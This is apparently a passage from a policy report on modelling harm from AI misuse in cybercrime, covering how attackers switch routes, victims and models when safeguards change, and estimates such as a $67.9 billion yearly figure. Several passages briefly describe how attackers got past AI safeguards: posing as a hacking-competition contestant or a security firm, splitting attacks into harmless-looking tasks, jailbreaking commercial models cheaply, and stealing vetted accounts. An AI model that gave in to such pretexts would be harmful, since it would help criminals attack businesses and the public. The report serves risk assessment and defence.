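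Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of passing an identity check. If a check wrongly accepts 2% of false applications, an attacker who applies 20 times under different names has a 33% chance of getting in, assuming the results are independent. Attackers can also avoid the check by stealing vetted accounts. A programme with 2,000 customers and 50 users at each has 100,000 accounts. If criminals take over one in 1,000 each year, they gain 100 accounts, far more than the ten or so gangs in SaferAI's ransomware pathway would need.

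Auditors can test monitoring by planting known kinds of misuse. If monitoring catches all 100 planted cases, the miss rate for that kind of misuse could still be as high as 3%. Auditors also need to check which traffic the monitoring covers. A test on monitored traffic would not have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on its contractors' exchanges.

Much of this evidence may not be public, and nobody can yet compel developers to produce it under a common standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for falling below a minimum that applies to all developers.

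Securing the weights is especially important because theft can undo every other control. If there is a 1% chance a year that thieves steal a vetted model's weights and publish them, then with a factor of 2 for downloadable weights, this risk alone adds 0.02 to the exposure factor, even if no attacker ever gets a vetted account. That exceeds the limit of about 0.015 that Anterola and colleagues calculate for keeping added harm below $1 billion a year.

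## Model attackers who change their methods and targets

The exposure factor measures how much help attackers can get from one model, but not what they do when a safeguard stops them. They might try another method, pick an easier victim, move to another model, carry on without AI or give up. Each choice leads to a different amount of harm, even though the model's capability score stays the same.

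### A safeguard that blocks one of two routes

Suppose criminals use a model in 100 attempts a year to break into companies. They take route A in 60 attempts, of which 10% succeed, and route B in the other 40, of which 8% succeed. Each success does $10 million of harm, so the total is $92 million a year. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts the success rate on route A to 2%.

| What happens to the 60 attempts on route A | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Successes | Harm per year |
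|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 40 | 9.2 | $92 million |
| All stay on A | 60 | 40 | 4.4 | $44 million |
| Half switch to B | 30 | 70 | 6.2 | $62 million |
| Half switch, a quarter give up | 15 | 70 | 5.9 | $59 million |
| All switch to B | 0 | 100 | 8.0 | $80 million |
| All give up | 0 | 40 | 3.2 | $32 million |

An estimator who assumes fixed behaviour would credit the safeguard with preventing $48 million of harm a year. If everyone switches, the safeguard prevents only $12 million. The developer might not notice the difference, because successful attacks by route A would fall to zero in both cases.

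One formula covers every row with the safeguard in place:

**harm in $ millions = 44 + 36 × share that switches − 12 × share that gives up**

Both shares are fractions of the 60 attempts. Deterrence prevents the most harm when it stops attackers who would otherwise have switched routes. Each abandoned attempt prevents $200,000 of expected harm if the attacker would have stayed on route A, but $800,000 if they would have switched to route B.

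The formula also shows how precisely an estimator needs to know attackers' behaviour. If the developer's limit is $85 million, the safeguard is sufficient whatever the 60 do. If the limit is $70 million and nobody gives up, whether the safeguard is sufficient depends on whether more than 72% would switch. Specialists may be able to judge that even if they can't agree on an exact share.

The example assumes that people who leave route A do as well on route B as those already using it. If they lack the right skills and succeed only 5% of the time, harm after a complete switch is $62 million instead of $80 million. Switching can also cause a safeguard to increase total harm. Suppose each success by route B does $15 million of harm but earns the criminals no more than a success by route A. Total harm would then be $108 million before the safeguard and $120 million after everyone switched. The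 criminals had no reason to prefer route B before the safeguard, because they care about their income and not their victims' losses.

### How terrorism analysts met the problem

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk, to guide spending on defence. The model used an event tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear plants. The tree branched to show the different ways an attack could unfold, with a probability on each branch. Specialists supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions, such as which target to attack.

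The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by a committee of outside experts, objected to this treatment of decisions. A terrorist group, unlike a nuclear plant, may study the precautions against it and look for a way past them. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each terrorist choice rather than take it as an input. It advised against using DHS's assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. The committee accepted that specialists could estimate terrorists' choices directly, but only if each estimate took account of the defences and resources involved, which it considered a daunting task.

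In a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) also argued that an event tree would have led analysts to dismiss the attacks of September 11, 2001, because multiplying the small probabilities of each choice gives a tiny number. This argument is less convincing, because any exact plot is improbable in advance and a sound model adds up the risk from all the plots that terrorists might choose. The better objection is that the probabilities change when the defences do.

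In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its specialists had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also criticised the committee's alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices would do the most damage, which even the government's own models could not always predict. DHS argued that a model of terrorists' choices should use the consequences they expect, which may be quite different from the real ones.

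In 2010 Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended event trees in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so a probability for a terrorist's action is not fundamentally different from one for a storm. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with several small counterexamples. (Gerald Brown had served on the National Research Council committee.)

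In one example, specialists rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who learns the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably guarded against, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work, so the third becomes the most likely attack because the specialists ranked it third. AI developers face a similar problem when they publish what their filters cover, since attackers can read it too.

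Another example does not involve a leak. A terrorist can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths to 200,000 whichever plan the terrorist uses. Plan B looks more likely to succeed, so a conventional analyst would predict that the terrorist will choose it and recommend protecting heavily against it.

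But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the terrorist uses it. Otherwise the terrorist falls back on plan A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Light protection against both plans is then better, with 144,000 expected deaths against 180,000 for heavy protection against plan B. Without this research, heavy protection against plan B is better, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the usual multiplication leaves out. AI could matter here even if it left the success rate of each plan unchanged, because a model that makes plans easier to test also helps attackers choose between them.

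Brown and Cox's most important example for harm models concerns historical success rates. The table combines their invented figures.

| Attackers | Success on route A | Success on route B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often on route B as on route A. Route A looks more dangerous in the top row, and so like the one to defend, only because the elite mostly use it. If a new defence pushed everyone from A to B, successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030. The example doesn't explain why the elite mostly use route A. If they knew route B was so reliable, they would presumably have used it more often, unless it cost more or paid less. The example shows that pooled success rates can mislead, but not that they often do. AI estimates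 run this risk because baselines such as the ransomware figures given earlier average over gangs of different skill.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the proposed methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

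Brown and Cox argue correctly that we can't use probabilities estimated under today's defences to tell what attackers would do under different ones. Such probabilities may still be useful for estimating harm while the defences stay the same, and a counterexample to one method is not evidence that another predicts better. But estimating the harm from an AI release requires comparing different safeguards, so the estimate has to model how attackers' choices depend on them.

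### Attackers who always take the best route

The simplest way to model attackers who adapt is to treat attack and defence as a game. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, describes a game with three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker observes it and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. For example, a government can hand out only the vaccine it has stocked, and a firm can restore only the files it has backed up.

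The analyst solves the game backwards. For each defence, the analyst works out how much damage would remain after the final stage and finds the attack that would do best. The analyst then picks the defence that makes this best attack least harmful. The next table shows this calculation for the two-route example, without the final stage, and adds two invented alternatives that cost the developer the same as the original safeguard.

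| Safeguard | Harm if attackers don't change | Harm if all take the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92 million | $100 million |
| Cut A to 2% | $44 million | $80 million |
| Cut B to 2% | $68 million | $100 million |
| Cut both to 5% | $50 million | $50 million |

Blocking route A is best if attackers don't change their behaviour, but partially protecting both routes is much better if they take the best open route. A developer that ignored switching when comparing safeguards would choose the wrong one.

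To model attackers with a game, an analyst needs the success rate and harm of every route under every defence. The analyst doesn't have to estimate what attackers intend, because the game assumes that they know which route is best and want what the defender fears. The National Research Council chapter defends this assumption as cautious, since an attacker with other aims would do less damage than the game predicts. That is true only if the list of routes is complete. The assumption also doesn't describe some attackers well. In the first row, the game predicts that everyone would take route A and cause $100 million in harm, but 40 of the 100 attempts used route B. Either some attackers didn't know the best route or route A wasn't best for them.

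Spreading protection works when there are few routes. If attackers could freely use any of ten routes, each with an 8% success rate, blocking one would not reduce their chance of success. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, call a system *defensible* if a modest investment can greatly reduce the damage from an attack. Where defensibility is low, they recommend considering deterrence or emergency response instead of protecting more targets. They also point to protection that covers many targets at once, such as border security. For AI misuse, such measures include policing and faster repair of software flaws, which can reduce harm whichever model the attackers use.

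### Attackers who usually take the better route

Real attackers make mistakes, follow habits and lack information. A probabilistic choice model allows for this by making better routes more popular without making them universal. Gutfraind (2010), in *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups*, used one to study how terrorists choose countries. The chance of choosing a plan is proportional to:

**e^(−λ × cost)**

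Here a plan's *cost* includes the risk of failure, with the value of success subtracted. The number λ describes how well informed the attackers are. When λ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the lowest-cost plan.

If success rate is the only thing that makes a route attractive in the two-route example, the original 60 to 40 split means that a two-point advantage in success made route A 1.5 times as popular as route B. After the safeguard, route B has a six-point advantage, three times as large, so it becomes 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as popular as route A. About 77 attempts would use route B and 23 would use route A, causing $66 million in harm.

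That figure depends heavily on λ, and one observed split isn't enough to estimate λ. Attackers might prefer route A partly because they already have the tools for it. If habit explains half of the original preference, they respond about half as strongly to success rates, and harm after the safeguard is $56 million. If they respond twice as strongly as first assumed, and something else discourages them from using route A, harm is about $77 million. The best evidence would be a record of how attackers' choices changed after an earlier defence came into use.

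Gutfraind's results show both the use and the weakness of such models. In the model, closing the United States to foreign plots raised the threat to most other rich countries, most of all Japan. The model also predicted that almost all plots would target the United States, but the record for 1990 to 2008 includes many attacks on France, Britain and other countries. Gutfraind gives plausible reasons for the mismatch, such as that some groups have only local enemies. These reasons also mean that a model that gives every attacker the same aims can miss much of what attackers do.

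A model can also let attackers give up, and the effect of this option may be abrupt. In Gutfraind's model, an attack on the United States was worth 54 units to the group and an attack on France 6.8. Raising the value of giving up had little effect until it reached about 35 units, after which attacks fell. An estimator therefore shouldn't assume that a safeguard that makes crime slightly harder will deter slightly more criminals.

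The estimator has to count near-identical options as one. Suppose attackers are equally drawn to a rival company's model and an open-weight one. If the estimator adds a second open-weight model almost identical to the first, the formula raises the share of attackers using open-weight models from half to two-thirds, although attackers have gained nothing new.

### Attackers with their own aims and beliefs

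*Adversarial risk analysis* keeps the idea that attackers choose what suits them best, but doesn't assume that the defender knows what that is. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe how the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, then works out what the attacker would probably do. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out a simulation for this, which for a developer choosing a safeguard would run as follows:

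1. Choose a safeguard to evaluate.
2. Draw one possible attacker at random, with particular aims, costs and beliefs about each route's chance of success.
3. Find the option that this attacker would prefer, including giving up.
4. Repeat many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an option is its estimated probability.
5. Combine those probabilities with the defender's own estimates of success and harm.
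6. Do the same for the other safeguards and compare the results.

The third step uses the attacker's beliefs to model the choice, and the fifth uses the defender's estimates to calculate the harm. Separating the two addresses DHS's complaint that terrorists act on the consequences they expect.

In a small version of the two-route example, a successful attack pays the criminals $500,000. An attempt costs $20,000 by route A. By route B, it costs $30,000 for two-thirds of those now using route A and $50,000 for the other third, who would need to hire help. Before the safeguard, route A earns an average of $30,000 an attempt (10% of $500,000, minus the cost), which beats route B for everyone in this group. After the safeguard, route A loses an average of $10,000 an attempt. Criminals who know this will switch to route B if it costs them $30,000, since they can still earn an average of $10,000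 an attempt, and give up if it costs $50,000.

Suppose half the group hasn't yet realised that the safeguard works. Their 30 attempts stay on route A, while of the other 30, 20 move to route B and 10 stop, so harm is $54 million a year. Once everyone realises it works, 40 attempts have moved and 20 have stopped, and harm is $64 million a year. A safeguard can therefore look better in its first months than it will later, even if nobody has found a way around it.

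The method's weakness is how much the defender has to guess. Banks and colleagues consider the attacker's choice the hardest quantity to obtain. They add that the defender may not even know how the attacker makes decisions. The attacker might calculate, copy others or try to predict the defender's reasoning, and each possibility needs a different model.

Limited computing power can also be an obstacle. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considered two sides dividing resources among targets in steps of 10%. An exact solution took over a million calculations for two targets and 10 quadrillion for five, so larger problems need approximations. Modeling a criminal's choice among five or six AI models is a much smaller problem. For most AI misuse, modelers will lack data on attackers, not computing power.

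| Method | What it assumes about attackers | Data needed beyond success rates and harm for each route | Harm with route A cut to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | They carry on as before | Past choices | $44 million |
| Attacker-defender game | They know the best route and take it | Limits on each side's resources | $80 million |
| Probabilistic choice | Better routes attract more of them | How choices changed after earlier defences | $56–77 million |
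| Adversarial risk analysis | They do what seems best to them | Their income, costs and beliefs | $54 million, then $64 million |

An estimator can begin with the two extremes, since they need the least data. If both are on the same side of the limit, a more elaborate model of switching can't change the decision unless it adds a route the extremes left out. If the limit lies between them, Brown and Cox would have the defender list every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. This rule is reasonable for rare catastrophes. For common crime, where the data are better and too much caution blocks useful work, a developer may prefer to estimate how much attackers switch.

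### When a gang moves to another model

Attackers who misuse AI can switch models as well as methods. In the earlier extortion example, gangs did $100 million of harm a year without AI, $156 million with a weaker model and $240 million with full use of the new one. Suppose 100 similar gangs do all of this harm, so each does $1 million, $1.56 million or $2.4 million a year depending on its tools. Twenty of them never use AI. The other 80 use the best model they can get, and 30 of these get past the new model's safeguards.

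| Situation | Gangs with the new model | Gangs with the weaker model | Gangs without AI | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model not released | 0 | 80 | 20 | $145 million |
| Released without safeguards | 80 | 0 | 20 | $212 million |
| Released with safeguards; blocked gangs use the weaker model | 30 | 50 | 20 | $170 million |
| Released with safeguards; blocked gangs go without AI | 30 | 0 | 70 | $142 million |

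An estimator gets the last row by multiplying the added harm by a 30% chance of access. This implies that releasing the new model would make the world slightly safer, which is absurd. The error comes from assuming that 50 gangs would stop using AI altogether because one company refused them access.

With switching included, the safeguards prevent $42 million of harm a year and the release adds $25 million. Both figures depend on the gap between the two models. If the weaker model improved until each gang using it did $2.2 million of harm, the safeguards would prevent only $10 million and the release would add $6 million, but total harm would rise from $170 million to $202 million. A developer could then correctly report that its release was adding less harm, even though the public was worse off. These estimates can go out of date quickly because open-weight models keep improving.

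A gang can also use commercial models instead of open weights, and FAR.AI found that some of these are cheap to jailbreak. If a stronger safeguard blocks the gang on one model, it can often buy a way around the safeguards on a competitor's. Each company's safeguards therefore push some attackers towards its competitors, much as border security in Gutfraind's model pushes terrorists towards other countries. A company that counts only misuse of its own model will wrongly count those attackers as stopped.

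Attackers can also switch to easier victims. Suppose attacks on large firms succeed 2% of the time and each success does $20 million of harm, while attacks on small firms succeed 8% of the time and each success does $2 million. A gang that moves from large firms to small ones quadruples its success rate, but its expected harm per attempt falls from $400,000 to $160,000. Defending large firms has therefore reduced harm, but by less than we would estimate from a model that omitted small firms. The National Research Council chapter recommends looking for such options before attackers find them, using red-teaming in which people play the adversary and try to win. For AI, this would mean letting testers change models, victims and methods, whereas most jailbreak tests confine them to one model.

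Biological attacks are harder to model this way because they are too rare to show how attackers' choices shift after a new safeguard. Someone planning an attack in secret may also know little about which route is best. An estimator can still calculate the extremes, but any figure between them will rest on judgement.

### AI risk models mostly leave switching out

No published AI harm model appears to calculate how attackers would switch between AI models and methods when safeguards change. SaferAI's hacking models hold attackers' behaviour fixed. Anterola and colleagues include two ways into a network, but they don't model a gang that changes its AI supplier. Forecasters who estimate total risk may informally account for switching, but nobody can check how.

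*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) partly models adaptation by letting attackers spend more time when safeguards improve. It measures how long red-teamers take to get past a model's safeguards, converts that delay into a yearly risk from novices who use the model, and compares this risk with the risk from the same model without safeguards and from no model at all. But the calculation assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model, and that the model affects risk only through the time they need. It leaves out the option for a novice who faces 50 hours of jailbreaking to spend two hours setting up an open-weight model instead. If attackers do have that option, the calculation will overstate how much the safeguards reduce total harm.

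To add the missing step, the estimator would list, for each group of attackers, the available models, the time or money needed to use each one, and the harm the group could do with it. Any of the choice methods above could then divide the attackers among the models. This would be simple to set up, but finding evidence for the numbers would be difficult.

### What incidents reveal about adaptation

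Attackers adapt. Gutfraind writes that when airports installed scanners, terrorists switched to explosives that the scanners couldn't detect and to other kinds of attack.

Attackers misusing AI have behaved similarly. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini model had refused to help a hacker linked to China exploit a compromised system. The hacker then claimed to be a contestant in a hacking competition, got an answer, and used the same pretext for later requests. The same month, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as a security firm and split its attacks into harmless-looking tasks. In both cases, the attackers changed their approach but kept using the same model.

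Evidence that attackers change their methods is less direct. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had threatened to publish it instead of encrypting the victims' files. A model that counted only attacks ending in encryption would have missed all of these. But it isn't clear that AI or any safeguard led the criminal to skip encryption, since criminals can have other reasons to skip it when they don't need it.

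The clearest documented case of switching between models comes from defenders. Hugging Face staff switched to a downloadable model when commercial ones blocked their work. Attackers can do the same, and they have no reason to announce it.

Companies learn about misuse mainly from accounts on their own services, so their records include attackers who keep rewording a request but lose track of those who leave for another model. If misuse falls after a safeguard improves, attackers could have given up, switched models or become better at hiding. In the two-route example, harm ranges from $32 million to $80 million across these possibilities. To tell them apart, companies would have to share information about banned users, or investigators would have to record which models criminals used before and after a safeguard changed. Even a rough count from one such change would supply the most important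 number missing from the choice models.

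## Add up the harm, with defenders' response and uncertainty

For each attack pathway, the analyst now has estimates of the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack, with and without AI help. Most of these estimates are ranges, and some depend on each other. The total has to account for both, as well as for defenders' use of AI.

### Carrying ranges through the formula

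In the invented extortion example, gangs with full use of the new model made 1,500 attempts a year, succeeded 8% of the time and did $2 million of harm per success, for a total of $240 million a year. Suppose specialists are 90% confident that each of these inputs lies between half and double its central value. Multiplying the three low ends gives $30 million, and the three high ends, $1.92 billion. If the inputs are unrelated, that range is too wide, because all three would rarely be at the same extreme.

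*Monte Carlo simulation* solves this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values, recording the result and repeating the process thousands of times. The estimator can then read off the average, a range, and the share of results above any limit. The table assumes that each input follows a lognormal curve, on which doubling and halving are equally likely.

| How the three inputs are related | 90% range of harm per year | Average | Share of results above $500 million |
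|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $72–797 million | $313 million | 16% |
| Always high or low together | $30 million–$1.92 billion | $534 million | 28% |

Both averages exceed $240 million because high draws raise an average more than low draws reduce it. The specialists' ranges are the same in both rows, but the average in the second row is 70% higher. The truth is probably between the two rows, since a model that makes break-ins easier is also likely to attract more gangs.

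To find the harm that AI adds, the simulation should subtract the harm without AI from the harm with AI within each draw. Both cases should use the same value for anything they share, such as what an attack costs a typical victim. Otherwise some draws would assume a higher cost per victim with AI than without it, and would count that unrelated difference as harm added by AI.

### Bayesian networks

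A *Bayesian network* shows which quantities depend on which. Each quantity is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the earlier example of skilled gangs (90% success at each of two steps) and unskilled ones (10%), an arrow runs from skill to each step. We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If we learn that a gang has completed the first step, the chance that it is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and its chance of completing the second step rises from 50% to 82%.

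SaferAI stores each of its nine hacking pathways as a network of this type. The benchmark score is the starting node, with arrows to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the damage. The simulation samples forward from that score. Murray and colleagues kept the network simple, so it gives the chance that a whole attack succeeds but can't show what success at one step implies about another.

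*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader network. Its nodes would cover model capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and release conditions, leading to a final node with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". New test results or incidents would update every probability in the network. A regulator could use the network to estimate which advance in capability would most raise the chance of "intolerable", or which defence would most lower it.

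SaferAI's model and the threshold proposal by Jackson and colleagues differ more in scope and purpose than in method. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because they think simulation typically needs established historical data, but SaferAI runs its simulation on experts' ranges and draws the samples from a Bayesian network. SaferAI follows particular attacks through to a yearly cost, which helps a defender choose which step to block. The threshold proposal is meant to show whether overall risk has crossed a limit, and it includes defences in the calculation from the start.

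Researchers from both teams compared the approaches after a workshop with 22 experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. Modeling attackers and defenders who respond to each other therefore requires extra structure, such as separate nodes for each month. Large networks also need many numbers. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and a model with only ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated. When experts have to guess most of these numbers, a large network can be less reliable than a small one.

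The threshold proposal explains how to build and maintain a network but doesn't set a definitive threshold, so the available totals come from scenario-based models. Those models cover only selected attacks, so many may give only a lower bound on risk, according to the workshop paper. A lower bound can show that a release is too dangerous or that one defence is worth more than another, but not that a release is safe.

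### SaferAI's nine pathways

Murray and colleagues ran their simulation at three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best benchmark results of late 2025, and a future model that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. At the late-2025 level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine pathways. Expected harm from phishing rose most, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at researching targets and writing personal messages. Expected harm rose again at the level where the model solves every task. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts predicted that AI would give little help with sophisticated exploits at the late-2025 level but real help once it could solve every benchmark task.

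The two apparent decreases were in espionage and in ransomware against large firms. They partly reflect the simulated experts' narrow ranges, described earlier, because small reductions compound. If narrower ranges cut each of the four main factors by 10%, the total would fall by 34% even if AI had no effect. The same problem lowered individual factors in several pathways where the total rose, so those increases may be too small. "Seven of nine" is therefore not a reliable count of the attacks AI makes worse.

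The team divided each change in harm among the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. Because these factors multiply, the team assigned shares in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. In the extortion example, attempts grew 1.5-fold and the success rate 1.6-fold, so attempts account for 46% of the $140 million of added harm and success for 54%. These shares cover the full increase, whereas the separate effects of $50 million and $60 million add up to only $110 million.

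No single factor dominated across SaferAI's nine pathways, and attempts per attacker was not the largest factor in any of them. The simulated experts predicted that limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would hold attempts down. The results showed little sign that ransomware gangs would switch to larger firms. More attackers targeted large infrastructure facilities, but successful attacks on them grew less than those on small ones.

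The ranges grew wider as capability increased. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. In the ransomware pathway that human experts also estimated, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad cases determined the expected harm.

The published error bars understate this uncertainty. They cover only the middle half of the results with AI, measured against a single average for the baseline, which ignores the baseline's own uncertainty. The models also leave out new defences because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

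### How Anterola and colleagues reach $67.9 billion

Unlike SaferAI, Anterola and colleagues calculate a total for all cybercrime. They assume public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, start from the $500 billion baseline and multiply four numbers for each pathway:

**added harm = baseline attempts × share of extra attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × harm per success**

| Pathway | Baseline attempts per year | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate: baseline → extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
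|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 10% → 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Basic malware | 20 million | 15% | 10% → 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 17% → 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 20% → 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 50% → 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
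| Data theft and extortion, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 50% → 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four pathways for elite attackers and states | about 3,300 | 2–5% | 10–20% → 0.1–1% | $50 million–$10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

In the first row, AI leads to 16 million extra phishing attempts. Of these, 12%, or 1.92 million, succeed. Each success causes $10,000 of harm, for a total of $19.2 billion. The first four rows cover common attacks that need little skill, and they account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total harm across all rows.

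The formula counts only the harm from extra attempts. It assumes that the 80 million phishing attempts criminals already make would still succeed 10% of the time, as if none of those criminals used the new model. If existing attackers in the first six rows also reached the higher success rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of 2.4, even with the same inputs.

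The capability score has little effect on the estimate of total harm. Anterola and colleagues set the success rate for the extra attacks on large firms at 60%, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The total is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's 20%, and still $49.9 billion with a model that never completes the network, because the assumptions about phishing, fraud and basic malware don't depend on the score. The calculation would therefore put many weaker models far above $1 billion too, so it is little help in deciding which models need restrictions.

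A completion rate also isn't a real-world success rate. Anterola and colleagues also estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and get 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap between the two estimates as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the estimated added harm to large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

### How far safeguards would have to cut exposure

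To keep added harm within a limit, the exposure factor can be at most the limit divided by the harm under public access. For a limit of $1 billion, that is $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion, or about 1.5%. For $500 million, it is 0.74%. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumed factors, safety filters on a public model would leave $39.3 billion of added harm a year, far above either limit. Downloadable weights would double the public-access figure to $135.8 billion.

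The estimated harm from vetted access is $0.32 billion, which is within the limit. About half of that comes from gangs that attack large firms, for which the calculation uses an exposure factor of 0.9%. If the true factor were 4.7%, the total harm from vetted access would reach $1 billion. Nobody has measured the factor well enough to distinguish 0.9% from 4.7%, so the calculation doesn't show that vetted access is safe.

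### Defenders who also use AI

The $67.9 billion is a gross figure, calculated on the assumption that defenders get no benefit from AI. That assumption matters most for the common attacks. Anterola and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that AI defences are most mature there, since large technology companies already run them at scale and can spot patterns that no single victim would see.

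They test the assumption by supposing that defenders prevent 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from common attacks. Separately, they vary the baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The table combines the two tests and adds a row in which defenders prevent all the added harm from common attacks.

| Added harm from common attacks that defenders prevent | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline | Exposure limit for $1 billion ($500 billion baseline) |
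|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 25% | $11.1 billion | $55.5 billion | $111.0 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $8.6 billion | $43.1 billion | $86.2 billion | 2.3% |
| 75% | $6.1 billion | $30.7 billion | $61.3 billion | 3.3% |
| All | $3.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $36.5 billion | 5.5% |

Every total is above $1 billion. Even with the lowest baseline and no added harm from common attacks, public access adds $3.7 billion a year.

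But defensive AI could reduce existing harm as well as the harm that AI adds, because a firm that uses it to repair its systems also stops some attacks that would have happened anyway. If defensive AI cut existing cybercrime losses by about 13%, it would offset nearly all of the $67.9 billion in added harm, leaving a net harm of $1 billion. Nobody has shown that it would cut losses by that much, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

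A developer can't credit all of that benefit to a public release, because banks, software companies and security firms could get the same help through vetted access. A public release adds protection only for people who wouldn't qualify for that access, such as small firms and volunteer programmers, and the added protection depends on whether they would install the fixes.

### Weak inputs and a comparison that doesn't fit

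Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and fitted the ten baseline pathways to the $500 billion total. Common attacks therefore dominate because of a modelling choice, not a finding. Changing the baseline scales every pathway by the same amount, so it doesn't test the split between pathways or the assumed effects of AI.

They also used single values throughout and left simulation for later work, so the $67.9 billion has no range. Simulation would help only if the input ranges came from evidence or structured elicitation. Some pathways also overlap, which a simple sum ignores. Stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, for example, so one attack may belong to two rows. Anterola and colleagues recommend replacing the sum with an attack tree or causal graph, which would count each final outcome once.

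They consider it robust that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year for every baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than their full table of inputs. It holds if public access raises cybercrime losses by more than 1% with the lowest baseline, or by more than 0.2% with the central one. Many people who reject the $67.9 billion estimate would accept this conclusion.

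The $1 billion limit in California's SB 53, however, applies to a single incident, not a yearly total. Only two of Anterola and colleagues' pathways cost more than $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and a strategic compromise on a national scale ($10 billion). By their figures, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these types a year, or one in nearly 400 years. These attacks account for only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

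### Rare extreme losses

That reassuring number follows from Anterola and colleagues' assumption that AI draws less skilled newcomers into elite attacks, where almost all of them fail, and doesn't help the states already carrying out such attacks. If AI instead raised the existing attackers' success rate from 10% to 11% in those two pathways, it would add $3 billion of harm and about 0.7 more billion-dollar incidents a year. Their baseline already contains about seven such incidents a year, a frequency they didn't check against incident records.

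Experts surveyed for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* expected more harm from worms alone than Anterola and colleagues attribute to all four elite pathways. Worms are programs that spread from one computer to another without human help. When the experts assumed that AI able to assist such attacks was widely available, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage a year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would help most.

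Extreme losses are hard to capture by asking experts for a best guess and a range, as is usually done. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $2 million and 1% cost $1 billion. The average is about $12 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $2 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and they note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount rather than the average harm.

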